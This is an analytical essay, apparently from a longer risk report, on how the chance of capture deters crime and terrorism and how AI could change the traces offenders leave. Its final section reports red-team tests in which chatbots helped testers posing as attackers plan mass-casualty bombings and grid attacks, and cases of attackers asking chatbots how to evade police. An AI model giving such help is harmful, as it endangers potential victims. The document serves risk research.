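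The evidence on policing is more consistent. In September 1944, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose less. More recently, crime fell around the National Mall in Washington when terrorism alerts brought more officers there. In a randomised experiment, researchers roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

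These studies mainly measure what happens when offenders can see a police officer. Nagin calls officers in this role "sentinels", and he thinks they account for most of the deterrence from policing. He finds little strong evidence that catching people after a crime deters others, and he doubts that better investigations make arrest much more likely.

This makes the certainty principle hard to apply to AI. A tool that removes traces would hinder the investigation after a crime, but it would not reduce police presence on the streets. Someone preparing an offence at home on a laptop would not encounter a patrol anyway. The more relevant evidence comes from cases where offenders became easier to identify after a crime and little else changed.

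### What offenders believe

Offenders can respond only to the risk they perceive. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) found that being arrested for a crime raises a young offender's perceived chance of being caught by 6.3 per cent, compared with getting away with it. Experienced offenders revise their estimates less, presumably because one arrest adds little to what they already know.

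The effect of an arrest on how likely people think they are to be caught also fades. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) uses data from two long-term American studies, Pathways to Desistance and the Denver Youth Survey. People arrested recently had raised their estimates of the risk substantially, while those arrested earlier in the period covered by the questions showed only small, statistically insignificant changes. Offenders who avoid arrest tend to lower their estimates, so a person with many undetected crimes and one old arrest may think the risk is slight.

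Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument by Nagin and the economist Steven Durlauf that a small change in a very low perceived risk of being caught can have a large effect on behaviour, because people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. This could help explain why advertising about enforcement sometimes works. It also means a false rumour that a tool makes its users untraceable could encourage crime, at least until the police start catching those users.

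### DNA databases in the United States

A DNA database lets police match material from a crime scene to people whose profiles they already hold. This makes those people easier to identify without changing the punishment or adding police patrols.

American states began to collect offenders' DNA in 1988 and gradually extended their laws to more crimes. *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (Doleac, 2016) compares men released from prison in seven states in the year before an extension with men released in the year after it. The two groups' criminal records and ages predicted nearly the same rate of reoffending, but the men released later were much more likely to have to give a DNA sample.

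For men convicted of serious violence, the requirement reduced the chance of a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17 per cent. With more controls, the reduction was 21 per cent. For serious property offenders, the reduction was 6 per cent in the simplest version, but it fell to 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant when Doleac controlled for the month of release.

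Convictions are hard to interpret here because a DNA database should lower them by discouraging some men from offending and raise them by helping the police convict the others. A fall in convictions therefore understates the fall in crime, and convictions could rise even if crime fell. An earlier draft, Doleac (2012), found that violent offenders with a profile on file were more likely to return to prison than similar men without one, and suggested that the higher chance of capture outweighed the deterrence. Since the two versions found opposite results for violent offenders, the American result alone would be a weak basis for an estimate.

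Doleac also looked at whole states between 2000 and 2010, and estimated that the growth of the average database reduced violent crime by 7 to 45 per cent and property crime by 5 to 35 per cent. These estimates are based on crimes rather than convictions, which avoids the first problem, but the ranges are very wide.

### The Danish reform

The Danish study has better data and a way to separate the two effects. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) examined a reform of May 2005 in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*. Until then, the police could add a suspect's DNA profile to the database only for a few serious crimes, and only if the profile was essential to an investigation. The reform let them add anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged men whose DNA went into the database rose from 4 per cent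 in May to almost 40 per cent in October.

Anker and colleagues compared men aged 18 to 30 charged in the two years before the reform with men charged in the two years after. They left out the summer of 2005, when police forces were short of staff and slow to apply the new rules. About 15 per cent of men charged before the reform had a new conviction within a year. Registration lowered that share by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent.

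The effect was smaller over a longer period. After three years, registration had lowered the share of men with a new conviction by 4.7 percentage points from a base of 37.5 per cent, a relative fall of about 13 per cent, and the result was only marginally significant. The number of convictions was about 20 per cent lower. Some men may have put off offending rather than given it up. But the comparison also weakened, because men who weren't registered at first could be registered when the police charged them again.

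The researchers separated deterrence from detection by using the time it took laboratories to analyse a DNA sample and report the result, which was usually up to four weeks. If the police charged someone within three weeks of a crime, a database match had almost certainly not led them to him. A fall in crimes solved that quickly must therefore come from men committing fewer of them. Convictions after quick charges fell by 43 per cent in the first year. Convictions after slower charges hardly changed, as we would expect if men committed fewer crimes but the police solved more of them.

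### From the Danish results to an elasticity

Anker and colleagues estimate that an unregistered man would have committed about 1.63 new crimes in three years, including unsolved ones. Registration reduced this by 0.52, or 32 per cent. It also led to about 0.077 extra detected crimes per man. Dividing 0.077 by 1.63 gives a rise of 4.7 percentage points in the chance of detection, from about 40 per cent, a relative rise of 12 per cent. Dividing the 32 per cent fall in crime by the 12 per cent rise in detection gives an elasticity of about −2.7.

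I would expect −2.7 to be too large, for a reason in the arithmetic.

Under the paper's definition, the 0.077 extra detections come from the crimes that registered men still committed, about 1.11 each rather than 1.63. Dividing 0.077 by 1.11 gives a rise in the chance of detection of 6.9 percentage points, or 17 per cent, and an elasticity of about −1.8.

The men's beliefs about the database could change the figure much more. Each had given a sample, so they knew about the database, but they may have overestimated what it could do. If they thought it raised their chance of being caught from 40 to 60 per cent, a rise of half, the elasticity with respect to perceived risk would be only about −0.6. Anker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and can't rule it out with their data.

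Most earlier research instead measured how crime responds to police numbers. The table includes estimates from another study by Chalfin and McCrary, which Anker and colleagues cite. The last column applies each elasticity to a 10 per cent fall, such as a fall in the chance of detection from 40 to 36 per cent.

| What changes | Crime | Elasticity | Rise in crime after a 10% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
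| Number of police | Burglary | −0.23 | 2% |
| Number of police | Robbery | −0.56 | 6% |
| Number of police | Murder | −0.67 | 7% |
| Chance of detection, as published | All crime, young Danish men | −2.7 | 27% |
| Chance of detection, with the adjusted division | All crime, young Danish men | −1.8 | 18% |

The lower figures for police numbers may be consistent with the Danish ones. Hiring 1 per cent more officers probably raises the chance of detection by less than 1 per cent, so crime should respond less to it than to a 1 per cent rise in the chance of detection.

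Applying the Danish figures to AI assumes that lowering the chance of detection increases crime by as much as raising it reduces crime. Nagin reports that crime rose substantially after reductions in police activity in Cincinnati, New Jersey and Oregon. These findings support the idea that less detection leads to more crime, but they don't show that the two effects are the same size.

### Was it deterrence or prison?

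Databases could also reduce crime by sending more offenders to prison, rather than by deterring them. Anker and colleagues tested this by adjusting each man's convictions for the time he had spent free. The estimated reduction became slightly larger, so prison does not explain it. They also found no increase in convictions for crimes committed before registration, which suggests that matches to old cases were not sending men to prison.

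Doleac's evidence that deterrence, rather than imprisonment, reduced crime is less direct. Larger databases had no statistically significant effect on arrest rates, which she takes as a sign that deterrence was responsible. Her main measure also helps separate the two, because it records whether a man had at least one new conviction, and going to prison for the first one cannot undo it.

Registration affected some of the Danish men more than others. Among those facing their first charge, it reduced the share with a new conviction within a year by 71 per cent, compared with 30 per cent among men with earlier charges. The effect was especially large for fathers, who perhaps had more to lose. Anker and colleagues warn against applying their results to the whole population. Someone who has never been charged has no profile on file, and the studies don't include people planning a massacre, who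 may think about punishment differently.

### When arrest is already unlikely

Many people who commit fraud or break into computers live in a different country from their victims. The police who receive the complaint can't arrest them directly, and the authorities where they live may be unable or unwilling to help. As a result, online offenders can face little risk of punishment even when they leave plenty of evidence.

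The share of cybercrimes that end in arrest or conviction is small, but it is hard to say how small. People sometimes quote a percentage, but such figures compare counts that don't match. The number of arrests usually comes from one country, while the offenders may be anywhere. The number of crimes depends on which victims report the crime, and on whether one fraudulent email sent to 10,000 people counts once or 10,000 times.

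Even an accurate arrest rate per crime would understate the risk that a repeat offender faces over a career. Suppose each fraud carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of arrest. Someone who commits 100 frauds has about a 10 per cent chance of being arrested at least once, and someone who commits 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. So if AI lets one person commit ten times as many frauds, it may increase that person's total risk of arrest even if it makes each fraud slightly harder to trace.

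Becker's model suggests that when the risk per crime is this low, reducing an offender's costs can matter more than reducing his chance of being caught. Suppose a fraud brings in £500 and costs £300 in labour and tools, and the offender regards prison as equivalent to losing £50,000. With a 0.1 per cent chance of conviction, the expected punishment is £50 and the fraud is worth £150 to him. A tool that made him completely untraceable would add £50 to that value, while one that halved his costs would add £150.

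For someone who values every pound equally, better concealment cannot be worth more than the expected punishment, which is small for online fraud. A robber with the same dread of prison and a 30 per cent chance of conviction has an expected punishment of £15,000, so concealment could matter a great deal to him. For the same reason, the Danish elasticity should not be applied to online fraud. It was estimated from men who already faced about a 40 per cent chance of detection per crime, and halving a chance of 0.1 per cent reduces the expected punishment far less than halving one of 40 per cent.

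The argument is weaker for people who have not yet committed a crime. They may believe that the police can trace any online crime within days, and that belief could deter them even if it is wrong. An assurance that AI will hide their identity might matter more to them than cheaper tools. Experienced offenders have had more chance to learn how low the risk is.

### Evidence from criminals' use of AI

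Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons why attackers would adopt an AI tool: it lowers costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires less skill, or helps them get past defences such as spam filters. The list does not include the chance of arrest, but it is based on the researchers' judgement, not a survey of criminals.

Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money, provides a partial test. Chatbots can write such messages cheaply and fluently, and AI companies have reported that some criminals use them for this. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an independent non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. Attacks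 then stayed roughly stable.

The closure made an ingredient of phishing more expensive or harder to get, and it apparently had a larger effect than the arrival of cheap, well-written text. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the e-mails was probably not what limited the number of attacks. They also mention researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers, who would have little use for better prose, deliberately make their messages implausible so that only the most gullible people reply.

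This fits the idea that costs matter more than traces when arrest is unlikely, but it does not separate their effects, because the free domain service may also have helped criminals hide their identities. Nobody measured how its closure changed their fear of arrest. The counts come from a period when chatbots mainly helped with individual tasks. Models have since become much more capable, and one that can find victims, write the messages and manage the replies removes more labour than one that only writes the e-mail.

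For online fraud, an analyst should first ask how far AI reduces the cost and skill needed for the whole operation. The chance of capture deserves more attention for violent crime, because it is higher to begin with and can therefore fall further. In the Danish data, the police solved about 80 per cent of violent crimes and 30 per cent of property crimes.

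## Does the prospect of capture or failure hold back mass-casualty attackers?

Unlike the young men in the Danish DNA study, who had years of freedom to lose, many mass killers expect to die during the attack, so a prison sentence is no threat to them. The political scientist Robert Pape made this objection about terrorists, describing many of them as "willing to die, and so not deterred by fear of punishment". Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) quote him in *Deterring Terrorism* as one of the sceptics they want to answer.

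### How many attackers expect to die

The researchers Jillian Peterson and James Densley built the Violence Project, the fullest American database on mass shooters, from the life histories of 172 people who carried out public mass shootings between 1966 and 2019. About 30 per cent had been suicidal before the attack, and another 39 per cent were suicidal during it.

Trager and Zagorcheva take their figures for terrorists from Pape's list of suicide attacks. There were 41 in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 from 2000 through 2003, so the rate rose from about 4 a year to about 44. These counts are old, and they don't show what share of terrorists were ready to die. Most of the attacks were also part of organised campaigns, in which the attacker often didn't choose the target.

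Neither group closely resembles people who might try to start an epidemic. Someone who wants to die in a shooting can do it in an afternoon, while building a virus takes months and doesn't offer that kind of death. Kaczynski and Ivins both tried to avoid capture after their attacks, and Breivik surrendered to the police. I therefore expect suicidal people to be less common among biological plotters than among mass shooters, but nobody has the data to check this.

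### What a willingness to die leaves in place

An attacker who expects to die in the attack can ignore the chance of arrest afterwards, r, but not the chance of interception, i. A tool might therefore affect his decision by hiding his preparations, but not by hiding his identity after the attack.

Even an attacker willing to die loses something if he is stopped early, because he ends up in prison without having carried out the attack. Trager and Zagorcheva build on this by treating an attack as a long process. They argue that a plotter gives up at any stage where the risks of detection and punishment outweigh the value of a successful attack multiplied by its probability. Success is least certain at the start, so a smaller threat can deter people then. Even someone who would die for certain success may not start a plot that will probably fail.

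Suppose a plotter values a successful attack at 100 and his own life at 60, so that dying in a successful attack is worth 40 to him. Arrest beforehand would be as bad as losing 30, and other failures cost him nothing. His plot has a 40 per cent chance of working if nobody interferes, and a 50 per cent chance of interception. Starting is then worth

0.4 × 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 = −7

and he stays at home. If the chance of interception falls to 25 per cent, starting is worth 4.5 and he goes ahead. If it stays at 50 per cent but AI doubles the plot's chance of working, starting is worth 1 and he also goes ahead.

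The reply has limits. If the same man places no value on his life, the first calculation gives 5 instead of −7, and he starts even without AI. The argument also depends on someone in a suicidal crisis weighing probabilities months ahead.

### What terrorists write about risk

In *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk*, Gill, Marchment and colleagues (2020) analyse more than 80 terrorist autobiographies and conclude that terrorists of many ideologies consider security and risk continuously and rationally. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has published a summary with examples.

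Security changed where Michael Stone, a Northern Irish loyalist, planned to attack, but it didn't make him give up violence. He dropped a plan to kill a politician at home because the house was too well protected, and looked for a weaker point in the man's routine. Later, in 1988, he attacked a republican funeral although he put the odds at 60:40 against him or worse, because he thought the chance to kill the republican leadership was worth the risk.

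CREST concludes that plotters' beliefs about security matter more than whether a measure is in place. Gerry Bradley of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) recalled that his unit regularly cancelled operations when an army helicopter was overhead. He believed its crew could read a newspaper over his shoulder. Experience can make plotters bolder. Ann Hansen, a former anarchist, wrote that a series of small crimes had left her relaxed about the police. Ordinary offenders similarly lower their estimates of the risk when they get away with a crime.

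Even Breivik, who expected his attacks to make him one of the most hated men in Norway, wrote about avoiding "unacceptable risks" when he explained why a plotter might work alone. Many of the other writers describe fear, doubt, paranoia and sleepless nights. Someone that anxious could abandon a plot even if the police knew nothing about it.

But we can't learn from these books how often that happens. The people who wrote them had already joined in political violence and lived long enough to write about it. That leaves out anyone who thought about an attack and decided against it, and most of those who died. A memoirist may also make a muddled decision look more calculated than it was. The autobiographies are therefore weak evidence of how many people risk stops from attacking at all, though they are good evidence that it affects how people attack.

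### Choosing a simpler weapon

Deterrence by denial can work on an attacker who is ready to die, because the risk of failure can steer him towards a weapon he trusts. In the European data on lone actors, every identified firearms plot led to an attack, compared with 45 per cent of explosives plots. A plotter who knew those figures and cared only about the result would choose a bomb only if he expected a bomb attack, once carried out, to achieve more than 2.2 times as much as a gun attack.

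An attack with a virus is much less likely to succeed. Righetti estimates that a STEM graduate without AI has about a 1 in 400 chance of building and releasing one. Even so, the estimates imply about 1,300 expected deaths per attempt, far more than any mass shooting has caused.

If Righetti's numbers are roughly right, someone who wanted to maximise expected deaths should prefer the virus even without AI. Almost nobody makes that choice. I think the most likely explanation is that attackers dislike a plan that will almost certainly achieve nothing, and that many of them want something a virus can't give them, such as a particular victim or a public death. If so, the expectation of failure is a large part of what holds them back. But plotters may simply not know the odds, or the numbers may be too high.

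In the AI scenario, the chance of a release rises from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 35. Expected deaths per attempt rise elevenfold, but the plotter would still fail about 97 per cent of the time. Whether that would tempt someone away from using a gun depends on how attackers view a low chance of success, and there is no good evidence on this. Righetti doubles the attempt rate, which is a guess about the same question.

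A person who settles for a gun still kills people, and a police force would not count that as a success. But it lowers the attempt rate in a model of epidemic risk, because a is the rate of attempts with the weapon being modeled. Trager and Zagorcheva make a similar point about the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The bombers chose Africa partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better protected. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that terrorists would be more motivated if they could easily reach the targets they valued most, in reply to some analysts who took the choice of Africa as proof that protection is futile.

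### Deterring groups through what they value

Trager and Zagorcheva were writing mainly about organisations. A large attack needs leaders, financiers, suppliers and supporters as well as the people who carry it out. Some of them don't want to die or go to prison, so a state can threaten a financier, for example, even if it can't frighten the bomber.

A lone actor does most of these jobs himself, so this part of their argument applies much less to him. It still applies to anyone whose help he needs. A friend who lends money or a room is probably easier to frighten than the plotter. If AI replaced some of those helpers, the plot would lose its most easily deterred members, who might also have talked to the police.

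Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring people who will risk anything for their cause by threatening the cause itself. They define motivation as how far someone values political goals above things like life, liberty and property. Even highly motivated groups can have something to lose if the state could make their goals harder to reach. The state must also offer something in return for restraint, since a group that expects the same treatment whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

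Trager and Zagorcheva use Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, as their example. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon. About 400,000 people fled and many civilians died, but the rockets into northern Israel continued. Under the agreement that followed, Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held. Within months of their article's publication, Hezbollah and Israel were at war and Hezbollah was firing rockets at Israeli cities. Ten years of partial restraint is still worth having, but a truce between two armed forces is weak evidence that threats would deter a person with no territory or followers.

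Some researchers accept that no threat can deter highly motivated terrorists whose preferences are exactly opposed to the state's, which for the United States included only parts of al-Qaida. Such a group might appear deterred while it builds up to a larger attack.

Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, reviews two decades of research on deterring terrorism. Researchers now divide terrorism into stages, such as recruitment, financing and buying weapons, and look for a suitable form of pressure at each one. A state can fight a group while trying to deter it from acquiring chemical or biological weapons. Sin says the literature has refuted critics who consider deterrence the wrong framework for terrorism. Researchers have shown that deterrence is possible in principle, but far fewer have measured whether it happens.

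### Crackdowns in Northern Ireland

The best-known test is *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, in which LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) studied six British interventions against republican terrorism between 1969 and 1992. They used a statistical model of the time until the next attack to test whether each intervention lowered the risk of new attacks, as deterrence would, or raised it through a backlash, for example by angering people who then joined or helped the terrorists.

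| Intervention | What the government did | Risk of new attacks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls Road curfew, 1970 | Sealed off and searched a Catholic area of Belfast | No clear change |
| Internment, from 1971 | Detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial | Rose |
| Operation Motorman, 1972 | Sent in more than 30,000 troops | Fell |
| Criminalisation, from 1976 | Treated jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and gave local police the lead | Rose |
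| Loughgall ambush, 1987 | Killed eight IRA members during an attack | No clear change |
| Gibraltar shootings, 1988 | Killed three IRA members | Rose |

The Crime and Justice Research Alliance likewise counts three interventions with a backlash, one with a deterrent effect and two with no apparent effect. LaFree and his colleagues found the strongest support for backlash overall. Each intervention was a single event in a conflict where many other things were changing, so the results can't isolate the cause. Motorman, for instance, came in the deadliest year of the conflict, so violence might have fallen afterward without it.

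The interventions also differ a lot from simply raising the chance that guilty people are arrested. Internment could imprison someone without evidence that he had done anything, so staying out of the IRA didn't guarantee freedom. Deterrence, as Trager and Zagorcheva define it, requires an offer to spare those who refrain, which internment lacked. Motorman put soldiers into areas the IRA had controlled, which is closer to the police patrols that reduce ordinary crime. It probably made attacks harder as well as riskier, and the study can't separate these effects.

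We also shouldn't expect the same backlash when the police arrest a lone attacker. The IRA could recruit angry people from its community, whereas a man who wants to kill strangers at random has few sympathisers to provoke. Publicity about him might still inspire imitators.

### What newer studies add

In 2006 Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley reviewed the evidence on counterterrorism measures for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of social policy. Among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, they found only seven that evaluated a measure with even moderate rigour. Some measures had no effect or were followed by more terrorism. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but terrorists appeared to switch to other kinds of attack, which fits the idea that blocking one kind of attack changes terrorists' methods more than their intentions.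 LaFree told Insurance Journal (2006) that deterrence alone "hasn't worked very well in practice".

Research has grown since then, but little of it measures attacks. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, a 2023 evidence map, includes 70 studies. Of these, 58 are about policing, and only 14 use the number of terrorist incidents as an outcome.

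In 2023, Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues published a result that looked ideal for risk modellers. *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* covered 28 European Union countries from 2006 to 2021 and reported that terrorism fell when arrests and convictions rose but not when sentences got longer. Criminologists find the same pattern for ordinary crime.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, checked the data behind this result and found that the variable meant to measure terrorist attacks took 292 different values in cases where there had been no attacks. It was also higher, on average, where attacks were less common. The original study had filled in missing data without disclosing it, so at most 180 of its 420 observations were usable. When Fitzgerald tried to reproduce the main estimates, his were at least 78 per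 cent smaller. After he removed the filled-in data, measured the variables more simply and corrected for testing several effects at once, none of the effects was statistically significant. This doesn't show that arrests fail to deter terrorists, but the original study should not be used to estimate the size of any deterrent effect.

*Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025) uses 177 months of data from Israel between 2009 and 2023. More imprisonment was followed by fewer attacks, while killing offenders had no significant effect. The paper calls the first result deterrence, but it could be incapacitation. The difference matters for AI risk because fear of arrest might deter an attacker with no record, but locking up known militants would not stop that person.

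Results also vary between countries. In *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?*, Wolfowicz and Salama (2025) compared Canada with Sweden and found that arrests affected the risk of later extremist violence differently in each. They warn against generalising from research on a single country.

Some terrorists may also differ from the offenders in studies of ordinary crime. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members*, a 2022 study of prisoners, found that the terrorists differed markedly from other inmates in their willingness to make costly sacrifices. This is a reason not to apply the Danish elasticity to terrorists, although it doesn't provide a figure to use instead.

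### Restraints that have nothing to do with the police

Terrorist groups have often held back for reasons of their own. *Global Counterterrorism* quotes the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins, who thought earlier terrorists wanted to preserve their groups, keep their supporters and avoid public outrage. A group that depends on donations, recruits and places to hide can lose all three if it kills the wrong people. Sin describes "deterrence by delegitimization", in which a state tries to persuade a group's own public that the violence is wrong, so that the group expects to lose support if it attacks.

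A lone actor has no members to lose and may need no donors. He also has nobody to tell him his plan is bad. But people in groups don't always object to bad plans either. Cathlyn Wilkerson, a member of the American radical group the Weathermen, recalled that nobody argued against a proposal to attack an army base, even though the mood was tense.

Some attackers who work alone still care what others think. Kaczynski wanted readers to take his essay seriously, and an epidemic that killed those readers would have defeated that purpose. A lone actor with a cause may therefore restrain himself for an imagined audience. Someone who wants only notoriety has less reason to, because outrage brings him the attention he wants.

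### Who responds to what

People who want everyone dead are the hardest to deter, because no punishment could outweigh that aim and they have no supporters to lose. But if they are patient, failure matters to them a great deal. Someone who thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of success today and a 10 per cent chance in five years should wait, because an arrest now would rob him of the better chance later. Kaufman similarly thinks such people are missing from the record because they are waiting for a weapon that would work. If he is right, the expectation of failure holds them back now, but would stop doing so once they believed that AI had made success likely. However, Trager and Zagorcheva note that terrorists who spend longer building up their capability are more likely to be discovered before they use it.

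The table shows how the evidence applies to four types of attacker. One person can fit several types or change type during a plot. For example, an attacker who first hoped to escape may later decide to die.

| Type | Punishment | Denial | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeking death | Little effect, except through dread of arrest before the attack | Probably changes the target or weapon; may not prevent violence | Fair on how many mass shooters are suicidal; thin on what stops them |
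| Hoping to escape | Probably some effect, since arrest after the attack matters too | Probably some effect | Thin: memoirs and case histories, with no measured effect |
| Serving a cause | Mixed for groups, with a risk of backlash; more promising against financiers and helpers | Probably some effect; loss of supporters may also restrain them | Mixed for groups; thin for lone actors |
| Wanting universal death | Probably none, except that prison would end their chances | Possibly strong while success looks unlikely; neither works on someone who will try at any odds | Very thin: mostly argument, with few cases |

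## Can AI reduce the traces an offender leaves?

Even attackers who expect to die must avoid discovery beforehand, so a tool that hides their preparations could matter to them. Offenders leave traces with people they know, on devices and company servers, in what they write, and in the things they buy and handle. AI could remove some of these traces and add others. The table distinguishes real cases, experimental findings, and guesses. Open-weight models are those whose files anyone can download and run on their own computer.

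| Possible change | Real cases | Experiments | Conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot replaces a human adviser | Plotters have consulted chatbots | Models carry out dishonest instructions that people often refuse | Police miss more plots as a result |
| A private open-weight model leaves no record with a company | Offenders use open models to make child abuse images | Such models often leave records on the device | Many plotters will choose them for secrecy |
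| A chatbot gives advice on avoiding the police | At least one attacker asked for it | Chatbots often help with targets and weapons | The advice makes capture less likely |
| Rewriting hides who wrote a text | – | Identification gets harder but often still works | Rewriting would defeat a real investigation |
| Software acts in a person's place | A model sent the police a false tip | People cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal | People become readier to use violence |

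Known cases of offenders using AI are a biased sample, because we usually learn about the AI use when investigators find the conversations. If an offender's AI use left no traces, the case would look like one without AI.

### Helpers who might talk

Someone who helps with a plot can back out, go to the police or tell a friend. A chatbot can do some of what helpers do, mainly explaining things and commenting on plans. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) examines twelve violent plots in which the plotters used chatbots. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025.

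A chatbot can also take the place of a confidant who might have called the police. Jaswant Singh Chail talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth before he was arrested with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, 2026). But nobody knows whether he would have told a person if he hadn't had the chatbot.

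Most lone attackers plan without help, so replacing human advisers with AI would remove few potential informants. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, 16 per cent had help with planning. If each of them had one helper, with a 10 per cent chance of alerting the police, replacing every helper with a chatbot would lower the sample's average chance of interception by 1.6 percentage points. The effect is larger for a plot that needs a team. If four helpers each have a 10 per cent chance of alerting the police, the chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent. If AI replaces three of them, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

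However, a conversation with a chatbot often leaves a transcript, unlike most conversations with a friend. Glazzard and his co-authors list this among the risks for terrorists, since their use of AI "may provide advance warning or evidence". They also suggest that worries about surveillance may be one reason terrorists have made only limited use of these tools. But ICCT cites interviews in which militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, told Cambridge researchers that they "use it a lot".

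### Models on the plotter's own computer

A plotter who runs an open-weight model privately avoids leaving a record with an AI company. How much this reduces his traces depends on what he would have done otherwise. If he would have used a hosted chatbot or a search engine, running the model privately removes a record the company might have kept. If he would have read a book, it removes no such record and may leave more evidence, because the model puts files on his computer.

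Those files can be useful to investigators. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines three popular programs for running models locally and ranks the traces they leave by their value as evidence. The most valuable include complete, timestamped conversations. The model files rank lower because they prove only that someone had the model. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) also found chat records, uploaded files and generated files in applications of this kind, and note that a generated file can be direct evidence of a crime.

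Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues warn in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* that investigators may find little in a phone's storage once a user has deleted a conversation with a local LLM. The researchers examine the phone's working memory instead.

A company's records can lead the police to someone they have never heard of, whereas the police see what is on a laptop only after they have some other reason to seize it, which in many cases means after the attack. Using a model privately therefore mainly makes it harder for the police to stop an attack beforehand. It does less to weaken the case against someone already under arrest.

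*A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that partly or fully open models have led to a major surge in child sexual abuse material online. The offenders may have chosen these models because they could remove the restrictions a hosted service would impose, rather than because they wanted secrecy. A plotter might have the same motive, in which case the missing record would be an unplanned side effect.

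### Advice on avoiding attention

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether chatbots will help with an attack. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten chatbots. Eight of them gave help in more than half of their responses, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. US federal investigators posed as members of the public, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all helped them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid, Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*.

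Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models. ICCT reports that a third gave useful help, while CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five failed the test. The two figures probably reflect different thresholds, since a model could fail a safety test without giving a terrorist much useful help.

None of these results measures concealment. The help GMA News describes concerned places to attack and weapons to use. A test of concealment would have to compare people who followed a chatbot's advice with people who didn't, and count how many in each group the police or a supplier noticed. A judge's opinion that a plan is careful doesn't show how many people would be noticed.

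Some attackers have wanted advice on avoiding detection. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading law enforcement, according to ASIS International. Investigators know this from his logs, so the questions themselves left evidence. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays a claim that the chatbot gave a Canadian school attacker tips on avoiding another account ban.

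Bad advice could still do harm. Suppose 100 people are considering a crime that carries a 50 per cent chance of arrest, and 10 would go ahead without AI. If a chatbot persuades all 100 that its advice halves the risk, when it changes nothing, 15 go ahead. The police make 7 or 8 arrests instead of 5, but there are five more crimes.

### Hiding and identifying a writer

Ted Kaczynski's brother recognised the ideas and prose in his manifesto. A chatbot could have reworded the prose to disguise his style, but language models can also identify authors from their writing. Recent studies measure both abilities.

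In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave several models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare. The main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or said who wrote them, so no model could have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews, while the only open-weight model in the test did so for 5 per cent.

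A model's success at identifying an author depends on how much of that person's writing it has seen. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, but the figure was 69 per cent for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year and 2 per cent for people with none. An older model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified no authors in a set of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. An attacker who has published nothing under his own name is therefore fairly safe from this method, though his family could still recognise his writing. Fable 5.2 also named the author of 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000, so a short threat should be harder to attribute than a manifesto.

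Desai and colleagues also tested rewriting as a defence. They had another model revise each text to make its style less recognisable while keeping its meaning. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 named the right person after this revision.

| Texts | Original | After rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Unpublished peer reviews by volunteers | about 41% | about 15% |
| Research papers (any co-author) | 35% | 31% |
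| Stories by 34 authors the model knew very well | 94% | 81% |

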